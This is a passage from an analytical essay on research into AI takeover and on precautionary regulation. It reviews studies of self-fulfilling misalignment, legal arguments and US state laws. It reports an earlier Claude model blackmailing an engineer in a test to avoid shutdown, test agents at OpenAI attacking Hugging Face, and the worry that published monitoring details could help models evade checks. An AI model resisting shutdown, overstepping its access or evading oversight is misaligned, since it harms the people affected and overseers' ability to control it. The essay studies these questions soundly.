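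Takeover research may also draw resources away from causes unrelated to AI. Jecker and colleagues report that the philosopher William MacAskill, who thinks that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, accepts that this view would direct resources away from the global poor. A donor who follows it might give less to malaria prevention and the same amount to AI ethics. That would be a serious drawback of takeover research, and a comparison of two kinds of AI research would leave it out.

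### Whether talk of takeover helps AI companies

In the *Nature* editorial that Price criticises, the editors also argued that the idea of AI as an all-powerful machine "works to the advantage of tech firms", because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar charge in *Scientific American* in 2023. They thought that AI companies directed regulators towards imaginary scenarios in their research reports, and hinted at theoretical disasters in their voluntary promises to President Biden instead of addressing real harms.

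AI companies have a motive to talk about AI takeover. Saying that a product might take over the world can make it sound powerful and worth buying, and a company that warns of distant dangers can look responsible without fixing present ones. In 2023, leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Investment in generative AI also grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion.

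Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT led to both the investment and the alarm by showing what the technology could do. They add that the statement's signatories included many academics and others with no such financial interest. Tobacco and energy companies, when they had influence over policy, usually played down the dangers of their products. Former OpenAI employees have accused the company of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about risks. If so, the company was unlikely to be using those risks as advertising. Frightening the public would also be a risky way to avoid regulation.

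Companies can benefit from dismissing the risk of AI takeover, too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculation about future abilities. If a company's motive were enough to discredit a view, it would discredit both his view and the warnings. A claim that suits a company can still be true, and whether AI systems could take control depends on the systems and the people overseeing them.

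The charge is more useful as advice about who should do the research. Jecker and colleagues see a conflict of interest when companies that profit from AI also provide the ethical guidance on it. The same conflict arises when a company assesses the danger of its own models, or can veto what an outside evaluator publishes. Publicly funding independent researchers would reduce the conflict, but the research would then cost the public more than it appears to when companies pay.

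### Whether safety work makes the eventual failure worse

A more surprising objection is that research on takeover could succeed and still do harm. In their 2025 paper *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not stop her from falling, so if she gets it, she will die instead of breaking a few bones.

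They argue that safety work on AI may be like the chalk, given four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. They count an event as a failure if it directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety work makes AI likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

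Suppose a failure this year would kill 10,000 people, and the toll doubles with each year of progress. Without safety work, the first failure comes in three years and kills 80,000. Safety work delays it to six years, when it kills 640,000. The work would then be worthwhile only if it also had a greater than 7 in 8 chance of preventing failure altogether. If the toll grew by only 10 per cent a year, a chance of about 1 in 4 would be enough. The argument therefore depends heavily on how fast the toll grows and how certain failure is.

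Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than danger. Cappelen and colleagues answer that human supervisors and off switches are fallible, and that near-perfect safety requires ever greater precision, whereas causing damage requires none.

Others reply that people can limit the damage, for example by restricting what a failing system can reach. According to the paper, some measures both prevent failures and limit the damage they cause, but most efforts to limit damage are likely to run into the same human weaknesses, and some are likely to delay the failure until AI is more powerful.

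The remaining reply is that people should consider the total harm instead of the first failure. In the paper's example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you do, the first successful attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000, so you clearly should. Cappelen and colleagues answer that with AI nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen regardless, and that a small disaster might prompt measures that prevent a large one. They accept that this makes the question complicated.

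The argument is weakest in assuming that refusing the climber chalk would protect her. That works only if a low fall makes her give up or climb more carefully. If she goes straight back up, she breaks her bones in the first fall and dies in a later one. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the equivalent of a low fall, far below the paper's threshold, and AI companies are still building more powerful systems. The case for withholding safety work in the hope of a useful accident needs evidence that people would respond to the accident in the right way.

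The third premise also applies much better to some research than to the rest. Training a model to follow instructions can make it safer and easier to sell, so it may well speed up the climb. A study that finds the climb too dangerous gives people a reason to stop it. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that their argument might support banning some AI research or moving away from certain kinds of safety work. Somebody would have to study the danger to know which it supports.

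### Whether models learn from stories about dangerous AI

Language models are trained on text that includes science fiction about murderous robots and research papers about deceptive AI. A model trained on such text may learn to associate AI systems with violent or deceptive behavior, and then behave that way when a user addresses it as an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training small language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. They filtered most discussion of AI out of one model's training text. For two others, they added invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total text, in which AI systems either misbehaved or behaved well. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the bad one.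 The invented documents covered one set of scenarios, drawn mostly from articles, but not a second set, drawn from textbooks.

| Training text | Bad choices, article scenarios | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about AI did make these models worse. But adding examples of bad behaviour harmed them much less than adding examples of good behaviour helped, and the harm did not extend to the textbook scenarios. Many of the good examples described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, so their writers had to discuss misbehaviour too.

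The researchers then gave every model the same further training, which turns a raw model into an assistant. When also instructed to be helpful and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34 per cent of the time, and the model trained on good examples did so 9 per cent of the time. Oddly, the model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour now did better than the ordinary one. These results come from multiple-choice questions and models far weaker than the leading ones, so they are limited evidence about how an agent running a company's computers would behave.

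In March 2026, OpenAI tried the method on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares three versions of the model. One was trained on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, one on the same number about misbehaving AI, and one on neither. After later training in reasoning, the versions still differed in the expected order on the original multiple-choice questions, though by less. In more realistic conversations, the first two mostly behaved alike, and at least as well as the third. When the models acted as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about misbehaviour may make the subject more prominent to a model, so that it learns good behaviour more easily.

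Anthropic had more success with good examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why an earlier Claude model would blackmail an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They think the model mistook the test for the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act, probably because of science fiction. In a related test, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude.

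Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on stories about admirable AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Together these reduced the blackmail rate from 65 per cent to 19. Stories alone also reduced misbehaviour in such tests, but these figures do not show how much of the drop came from the stories. The results may differ from OpenAI's because the documents and the rest of the training were different.

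Training a model on examples in which an assistant resisted temptation cut the model's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests from 22 per cent to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Careful writing about what an AI should do, and why, may therefore be part of the remedy.

The kind of character may also matter. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models trained on 6,000 stories about people. Helpful characters in the stories had one arbitrary habit, such as talking about bees, and dismissive characters had another. When acting as assistants, the models picked up the helpful characters' habit. If this holds for stories about AI, an assistant trained to be helpful may learn little from a villainous AI and more from a kind one that deceives people for their own good.

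Published safety research seems to have already affected at least one commercial model. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports that Claude 4 sometimes took on the role of a deceptive AI during training, probably because its training data included transcripts from Anthropic's research on deception. Anthropic had to train the behaviour out. Published details of tests and monitoring could also help a model recognise and evade them, which is a more serious problem than fiction about evil robots.

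Staying silent about AI takeover would not solve this problem. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios about AI, argued in 2025 that one more story has hardly any effect among the thousands that already exist, and that companies should clean up their training data if the problem proves serious. They can leave out some documents, label them as examples of bad behaviour or add better ones. If companies do this, a philosopher's paper on takeover creates little burden beyond the work of filtering it.

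### Ethical analysis and dangerous experiments

The danger is greatest when researchers build or run the thing they are studying. Swoboda and colleagues mention that researchers easily repurposed an AI system designed to find medicines, and it produced thousands of designs for possible chemical weapons. The demonstration was a useful warning, but it also showed others that the method worked. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so the study itself caused the harm.

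Experiments on models differ greatly in how much harm they risk beyond the money spent. Tice and colleagues deliberately made a model more inclined to misbehave, but it was too weak to do much harm. Each of their main training runs took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, which would cost $60,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. The budget is a reasonable guide to the total downside of an experiment like this, but a poor guide for a test of whether capable agents can break into computers, because it leaves out any harm the agents do if they get out.

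Because a study has to justify its risks as well as its expense, a funder should find out before paying for a test how researchers will contain the agents involved, and whether weaker models or a simulation could answer the same question. Ethical analysis needs far fewer safeguards, because ethicists can work out who should have the authority to shut down a company's agents, and what the company owes to people its agents harm, without giving any agent a new ability.

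## How far precaution supports regulation as well as study

The case for studying AI takeover is not enough to justify restricting AI. A research council that funds such study spends its own budget and leaves everyone else free to ignore the results. A legislature that restricts AI takes choices away from developers and may take benefits away from patients and customers, some of whom think the danger is imaginary. Legislators therefore need grounds for thinking that the rule would make a takeover less likely and that this is worth what people would lose. They also have to justify the loss to those who bear it.

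Nordmann's complaint about speculation carries more weight against regulation than it did against ethicists, because companies can't ignore a speculative law the way readers can ignore a speculative article. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, which the governor vetoed. Before training a model, developers would have needed to be able to shut it down completely. They would also have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes an industry group, the Chamber of Progress, which objected that the bill would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats".

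### Beliefs that reasonable people can reject

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* adds a political argument to its doubts about the probability estimates. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who gives odds on a horse race doesn't have to justify them, because listeners are free to ignore them. But an official who acts on a forecast has to explain it to the public, and can do so only if the forecaster can explain it.

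Narayanan and Kapoor think this matters most when a policy imposes a heavy burden that falls unevenly. Their example is a ban on open release, the practice of letting anybody download a model. The companies and people who benefit from open models would bear that burden because of a danger they may have good reason to doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this argument only to public policy, and do not object to academic forecasting or companies' private use of forecasts.

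Tokson replies that their principle would invalidate a large part of existing law and prevent most new regulation. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate the dangers. He imagines scientists telling the head of their agency that a new technology could do enormous harm to civilians, and that most researchers in the field think it likely to be very dangerous, but that nobody can give a precise figure. Few people would want the agency head to wait for one. Tokson thinks maximin supports regulating AI now, and he called SB 1047 a small step in the right direction. He accepts that officials might still reject a rule because they expect AI's uncertain benefits to outweigh its uncertain harms.

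He is right that the principle is too strong as worded. Governments enforce speed limits, planning rules and the licensing of medicines, even though reasonable people dispute the beliefs behind them. But his imaginary agency faces an easier decision than a real one would with AI, because its experts think disaster is likely. The survey he cites shows only that most AI experts give disaster at least a 10 per cent chance. He also concedes that there is more uncertainty about AI than in his precedents. Those precedents show that a government may regulate a danger without a numerical estimate of its probability, but they don't justify any particular rule on AI.

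A weaker version of the principle is easier to defend. It holds that the more a rule takes from people, the stronger its justification must be to someone who doubts the danger. Suppose a developer thinks the chance of an AI takeover is one in a million. A ban on training large models would put this developer out of business because of a belief the developer rejects. But the developer can see the point of a duty to report when the company's AI agents break into someone else's computers, without believing in takeover at all. Legislators can sometimes avoid the dispute over probabilities by choosing rules that both sides have reasons to accept, though such rules are harder to find among restrictions and bans.

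### Whether states already have a duty to regulate

Druzin and colleagues, who teach law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, go much further than Tokson. They argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of its existential risk. Their argument has five steps:

1. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law that reaches beyond the environment.
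2. AI poses a threat of serious or irreversible damage, so the principle applies.
3. The principle requires states to act and does not merely allow them to.
4. The right to life requires states to protect people from grave but uncertain threats, including threats from private companies.
5. The benefits of AI do not justify delay.

Druzin and colleagues support their claim about general international law with treaties on the climate, the sea, biodiversity and chemicals, and with European Union court decisions that apply precaution to public health. They add that the Rio Declaration placed human beings "at the centre of concerns", so a principle from that text suits a danger to humanity. But Principle 15 concerns measures "to prevent environmental degradation", and governments may adopt an environmental rule for the sake of people without extending it to other threats to them. Druzin and colleagues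 also cite contrary authorities in their footnotes. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst thinks the principle applies only to the environment.

In its July 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice called precaution a guiding principle for interpreting other rules, and said that such principles "do not constitute standalone obligations" within the climate treaties. It also held that precaution is part of the care states must take to prevent significant harm to the environment, and that a state that disregarded "plausible indications of potential risks" would fail in that duty. Precaution can therefore bind a state when it is attached to another duty, which helps the case for an obligation. But that duty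 protects the environment, which an AI takeover could leave unharmed.

The step about the threat itself is the easiest to defend. A threat with "plausible indications" is close to a "credible" one, in the sense of "supported". In 2025 Druzin and colleagues had to rely mostly on surveys, open letters and theoretical arguments, but the behaviour of AI agents in the summer of 2026 is better evidence.

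It is less clear whether the principle requires action. Principle 15 uses mandatory language, but it only forbids using scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay protective measures. The judge Antônio Cançado Trindade thought it might also be read as an obligation to act. The international lawyer James Crawford read it more weakly, as justifying regulation but not requiring it. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges decided that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. A country could use that decision to defend its AI safety rules against a trade complaint, but the decision does not oblige any country to have such rules.

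Druzin and colleagues also favour reversing the burden of proof, so that no AI product could go on sale until people fully understood its potential adverse effects, including any existential threat. They admit that this reading of precaution lacks enough international support. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice declined to infer such a reversal from a precautionary approach. The proposal would amount to a ban, because nobody fully understands the effects of any large model. Sunstein's objection to strong principles also applies, since the effects of withholding a model are not fully understood either.

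The right to life binds states directly and companies only indirectly. A state must not kill people arbitrarily, and it must protect them from threats that others create. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, wrote in General Comment 36 that this duty to protect covers "reasonably foreseeable threats", even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the same duty to a waste site and a reservoir close to people's homes. States must regulate how such dangerous activities are licensed, run and supervised.

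These precedents are weaker than they look, because engineers already knew what harm waste sites and reservoirs could do, and the Committee endorsed a precautionary approach specifically for environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development. Druzin and colleagues also cite the Committee's 2022 decision in *Daniel Billy v. Australia* to show that a threat need not be imminent. The islanders in that case feared that the rising sea would make their homes uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The Committee considered this threat but found violations of other rights, not of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islands. The evidence for sea level rise was also far better than the evidence for AI takeover.

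The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that regulators should wait until they know more, because AI will certainly bring substantial benefits while experts disagree about whether it threatens humanity's existence. Druzin and colleagues answer that international texts call for "cost-effective" measures, which is not the same as requiring benefits to exceed costs. They are right to distinguish the two. If a licensing system and a complete halt would reduce the danger equally, and licensing would cost a tenth as much, then licensing is the cost-effective choice. But someone must still decide whether that reduction in danger is worth the cost of licensing.

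Druzin and colleagues turn to Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle, which they say would justify regulation. But Sunstein attaches conditions to it, including considering what people would lose, and he calls strong measures on AI reasonable rather than obligatory. Druzin and colleagues also cite the European Commission's view that officials cannot reduce proportionality to an economic calculation, but in the same document the Commission tells officials to examine costs and benefits.

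Even if every step of the argument held, a state might satisfy the obligation with modest rules, since Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation open. Several of the authorities they cite mainly concern investigating risks and sharing information about them. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Romania because it had not seriously evaluated certain industrial risks or informed the public. In 2001, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea told Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks of a nuclear fuel plant. The International Court of Justice, in the opinion published by the United Nations, requires states to "actively pursue the scientific information" they need to assess a harm, and it expects more of them as the evidence of harm gets stronger. If judges applied this reasoning to AI, they would have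 a firmer basis for a duty to study takeover than for a duty to restrict developers.

### Rules for specific uses and redress after harm

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, has published arguments for the opposite view, mostly by Bronwyn Howell of Victoria University of Wellington. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) distinguishes risk from uncertainty. Engineers can manage a risk because they know what might go wrong. General-purpose AI models keep adapting, and people use them inside complex, changing institutions, so nobody can list all the possible harms beforehand, and rules cannot prevent harms that nobody has thought of. Howell concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns. She wants rules for specific uses of AI instead of AI in general, compensation for people who are harmed,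 and insurance to manage the uncertainty.

AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) compares AI with medicines, which companies test on people under supervision before regulators approve them. *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), an interview, discusses why the comparison fails. A drug company knows who will take its product and can control how it reaches them, but the developer of an open AI model may not know who is building on it. Howell's example of misplaced caution is the rule that a man with a flag had to walk in front of early motor cars. Lawmakers were thinking of runaway horses, although engines were easier to control. Pedestrians learned to watch for the flag and were unprepared for fast cars once it was gone.

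She also thinks early rules may create a false sense of security, and that the expense of complying with them may leave only the largest companies able to develop AI. The law already covers negligence and defective products. Howell notes that researchers at Stanford counted only 123 incidents of harm from AI in 2023, which is tiny compared with how often AI was used. That count is reassuring about everyday harms but shows very little about a rare disaster, just as a dry decade shows little about whether a dam would survive the worst flood in a thousand years.

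According to another post from AEI, people can manage a harm only if they can define it, detect it and design an instrument against it. The instrument must work, raise few false alarms and cost less than the harm it is expected to prevent. A rule against discrimination in AI lending does fairly well on this test. Lawyers can define the wrong, auditors can look for it by comparing applicants, and a rejected applicant can complain. AI takeover does worse. People can define it, but they can detect only some of the steps towards it, and nobody knows how many false alarms a warning system would raise.

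This is a good argument for regulating lending by its own rules, but it does not rule out precautionary regulation against takeover. Howell's point applies to ignorance, where nobody has thought of the outcome. People have thought about takeover a great deal, but they do not know how probable it is. A shopkeeper can fit a lock without knowing how likely a burglary is, because he knows roughly how burglars get in.

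Redress fails completely in the worst cases. In its summary, *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* describes a process in which affected people gather evidence for their claims, then receive and respond to decisions. That process needs a living claimant and someone able to enforce the decision. Extinction would leave no claimants, and if people survived a takeover, no court could make the systems in control obey its decisions.

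Having to pay compensation is also a poor deterrent when the harm would be much larger than the company's value. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of human extinction, which Posner valued at a minimum of $600 trillion. The expected harm is at least $600 billion. The company can lose no more than its own value, so its expected liability is at most $1 billion, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the danger. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists judgment-proofness among the distortions that affect whether insurance makes an industry safer.

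Insurers may not take on the role Howell has in mind. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers are excluding AI risks instead of setting standards for covering them. Of the nine criteria the industry uses to judge whether a new risk is insurable, generative AI fails three and has trouble meeting five more. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers would price AI risks in a way that encourages safety. One writer, replying on the blog of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), sees considerable room for insurers to reduce harm but agrees that many things would have to go right. Governments have acted as insurers of last resort for terrorism and nuclear accidents, as Trout (2024) points out. But those risks were not existential, and a government that had lost control of its country could not pay claims.

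Rules for specific uses of AI also take effect too late for some dangers. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so they had no customers, and a law on AI in hiring, medicine or lending would not have applied to them. Redress works better in this case, because Hugging Face survived and could seek compensation.

### One system at a time

Regulators who decide to take precautions still have to choose what to apply them to. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in a reply to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's paper on survival stories, thinks this choice may decide the result. She takes the problem from work by Johanna Thoma. Suppose precaution applies to anything with at least a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each new AI system adds a chance of 0.01 per cent. A regulator who considers the systems one at a time will approve every one of them. After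 200 systems, the chance of a catastrophe is

1 − 0.9999^200 ≈ 0.02

or about 2 per cent, which is twice the threshold. Noticing that the total is getting close to the limit may not help. The limit is probably vague, and one more system never seems to make the difference.

Vredenburgh thinks the principle will probably favour using a system if the regulator considers it alone, because the risk is tiny and the benefits are significant, but will probably recommend caution if the regulator considers the whole series. The principle doesn't determine which view is correct. She expects culture and politicians' time horizons to settle the matter, and their record on climate change makes her pessimistic.

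Lawmakers could avoid part of the problem by writing AI rules for a developer's whole programme instead of for each model. Climate law takes a similar approach. No single power station changes the climate noticeably, so a regulator who judged each one separately would never find a reason to act. But in the opinion published by the United Nations, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent harm still applies, because every state contributes to the accumulated emissions that do the damage. The court also allowed states to assess emissions through general procedures that cover many activities together.

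Adding up the risk from many AI systems would be much harder than adding up carbon emissions, because officials can measure carbon dioxide in tonnes but have no unit for the risk of takeover. The systems may also differ so much that most add no risk and one adds a great deal. In that case, it would make sense to examine systems individually, provided that somebody could recognise the exceptional one. Research largely avoids the scope problem because a study of how agents evade control can apply to many systems, including some not yet built.

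### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

Vredenburgh also draws on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the chance of an abrupt event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, as a nuclear war might. An accumulative risk builds up gradually as people put AI into more of the economy, politics and the armed forces. These systems become more fragile and more dependent on one another, and eventually collapse after a shock they could once have absorbed.

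For accumulative risks, rules against proven harms can also make a catastrophe less likely. Requiring a hospital to keep enough trained staff to work without its AI protects patients during everyday software failures. It also preserves skills that people would need if many AI systems failed or misbehaved together. A rule against faked news reports protects voters now and makes it easier for the public to find out what is happening in an emergency. The specific rules that AEI favours may therefore reduce catastrophic risk more than their supporters or critics suppose, and people working on present harms may sometimes want the same law as people working on takeover.

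But a system can become fragile before it causes visible harm. Vredenburgh gives the example of banks, which reduced their cash reserves over decades of deregulation. Because a bank that ran short could borrow from another, no failures prompted stricter regulation until reserves were so low across the system that a shock could bring it down. A legislature that waited for proven harm from each use of AI might similarly mistake a lack of visible harm for safety. It could also miss the connections between uses. For example, a hundred banks might each use the same AI model safely and then all sell the same assets at once.

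Vredenburgh recommends monitoring the whole system and testing its resilience, as central banks have done since the financial crisis. In a stress test, officials imagine a sudden shock and work out which banks could still pay their debts. An equivalent for AI might require a power company to show that it could run the grid for a week with its AI switched off. Such tests would help even if AI stopped improving, since existing models could still come into wider use. They would help much less against a decisive risk, such as a capable group of AI agents seizing control in a few days.

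### The evidence dilemma

Everyone in this debate wants better evidence, but they disagree about what governments should do in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their dangers appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may impose measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people exposed to a danger that has become much harder to control. This is Collingridge's dilemma on a shorter timescale. *Radical Optionality*, an essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock announced by LawAI, describes the same apparent choice between stifling innovation and endangering public safety.

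Waiting to regulate can also mean waiting until people are harmed. Cappelen and colleagues think that an accident is more likely than careful reflection to persuade governments to ban dangerous AI. Vredenburgh agrees but sees a moral problem. A regulator who enforces safety rules loosely in the hope that an accident will win support for a ban would be using the people it harmed merely as a means of protecting others. A regulator who does not intend an accident still has to hope for one that is bad enough to change people's minds but short of catastrophe.

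Researchers have argued about what "evidence-based" AI policy should mean. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned that requiring strong evidence for every regulation would lead governments to neglect dangers that are unprecedented or hard to measure. Tobacco companies had used demands for more proof to delay regulation for decades. Casper and colleagues thought the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, for example by making companies document and report what they know. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), put more weight on letting evidence shape the rules, but they too wanted policies that would generate evidence, including more transparency from companies and legal protection for outside researchers who test models.

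This agreement is important because voluntary research on AI is limited by what companies choose to share. Astronomers can look for asteroids without anyone's permission, but much of the best evidence about AI agents is in companies' private records. Even METR depended on what OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it see or publish. Druzin and colleagues cite Christopher Weeramantry, a judge of the International Court of Justice, who argued in 1995 that whoever creates a danger may hold most of the information about it. He was discussing French nuclear tests and used the point to support reversing the burden of proof, but it is a better argument for making developers disclose what they know. A duty to disclose is coercive, so the case for study alone does not justify it, but it needs only a little more justification because it burdens developers much less than a restriction does.

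### What the state laws require

Three American states have chosen roughly this middle course, and "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) describes the main duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they manage serious risks. It also protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which will require annual independent audits of such companies from 2028. "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require these audits.

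A sceptic about takeover can accept most of this, because publishing a framework leaves the company free to decide what goes into it, and an incident report concerns something that has already happened. The reporting deadline matters because the agents at OpenAI needed less than a week to organise. An episode like that could be over before a report was due under a 15-day rule, while a 72-hour rule would give officials a chance to hear about it while it was still going on.

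The laws also share weaknesses that critics had found in SB 1047. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) discusses the criticism that developers who assess and report on themselves may comply only superficially, and gives the example of Meta, which repeatedly assured regulators that it was protecting users' privacy while failing to do so. Illinois's audits partly address this, although an auditor can check whether a company follows its framework more easily than whether the framework is any good. Governor Newsom's veto message also warned that smaller, specialised models might become as dangerous as the largest ones, and New York's revenue threshold could also leave such models uncovered. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company the law covers.

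The table compares these laws with the other positions, using the list of responses that runs from attention to a ban.

| Position | Place on the list | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Attention and research | Forecasters carry on, but the state does not restrict people because of their estimates |
| Vredenburgh | Monitoring | Officials test how well society would cope if AI failed; precaution may not yield a ban |
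| Casper and colleagues | Required disclosure | Early rules make companies produce evidence |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Required disclosure | Companies publish frameworks and report incidents |
| SB 315 | Required disclosure and compulsory monitoring | Independent auditors also examine companies every year |
| Howell | Restriction of specific uses | The law otherwise deals with harm after it occurs |
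| Tokson | Restriction | Developers of the most advanced models must meet basic safety requirements |
| Druzin and colleagues | Restriction, or a ban until proof of safety | States must regulate, and on the strongest reading developers may not sell what they do not fully understand |

Howell's position is hard to classify because the list omits compensation and includes only responses that can start before anyone has been hurt. Her restrictions can also be severe for the uses they cover without restricting the development of more powerful models.

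Disclosure rules that require a company to publish, report and submit to audits do not by themselves stop it from releasing a model that it has honestly described as dangerous. An official who reads an alarming report needs a separate legal power to act on it, and may have only days to do so. A legislature could decide beforehand which findings would trigger a temporary halt, and require officials to lift it if further tests showed that the alarm was false. Developers would then know what evidence could lead to a halt, and could dispute the standard before anyone applied it to their own model.
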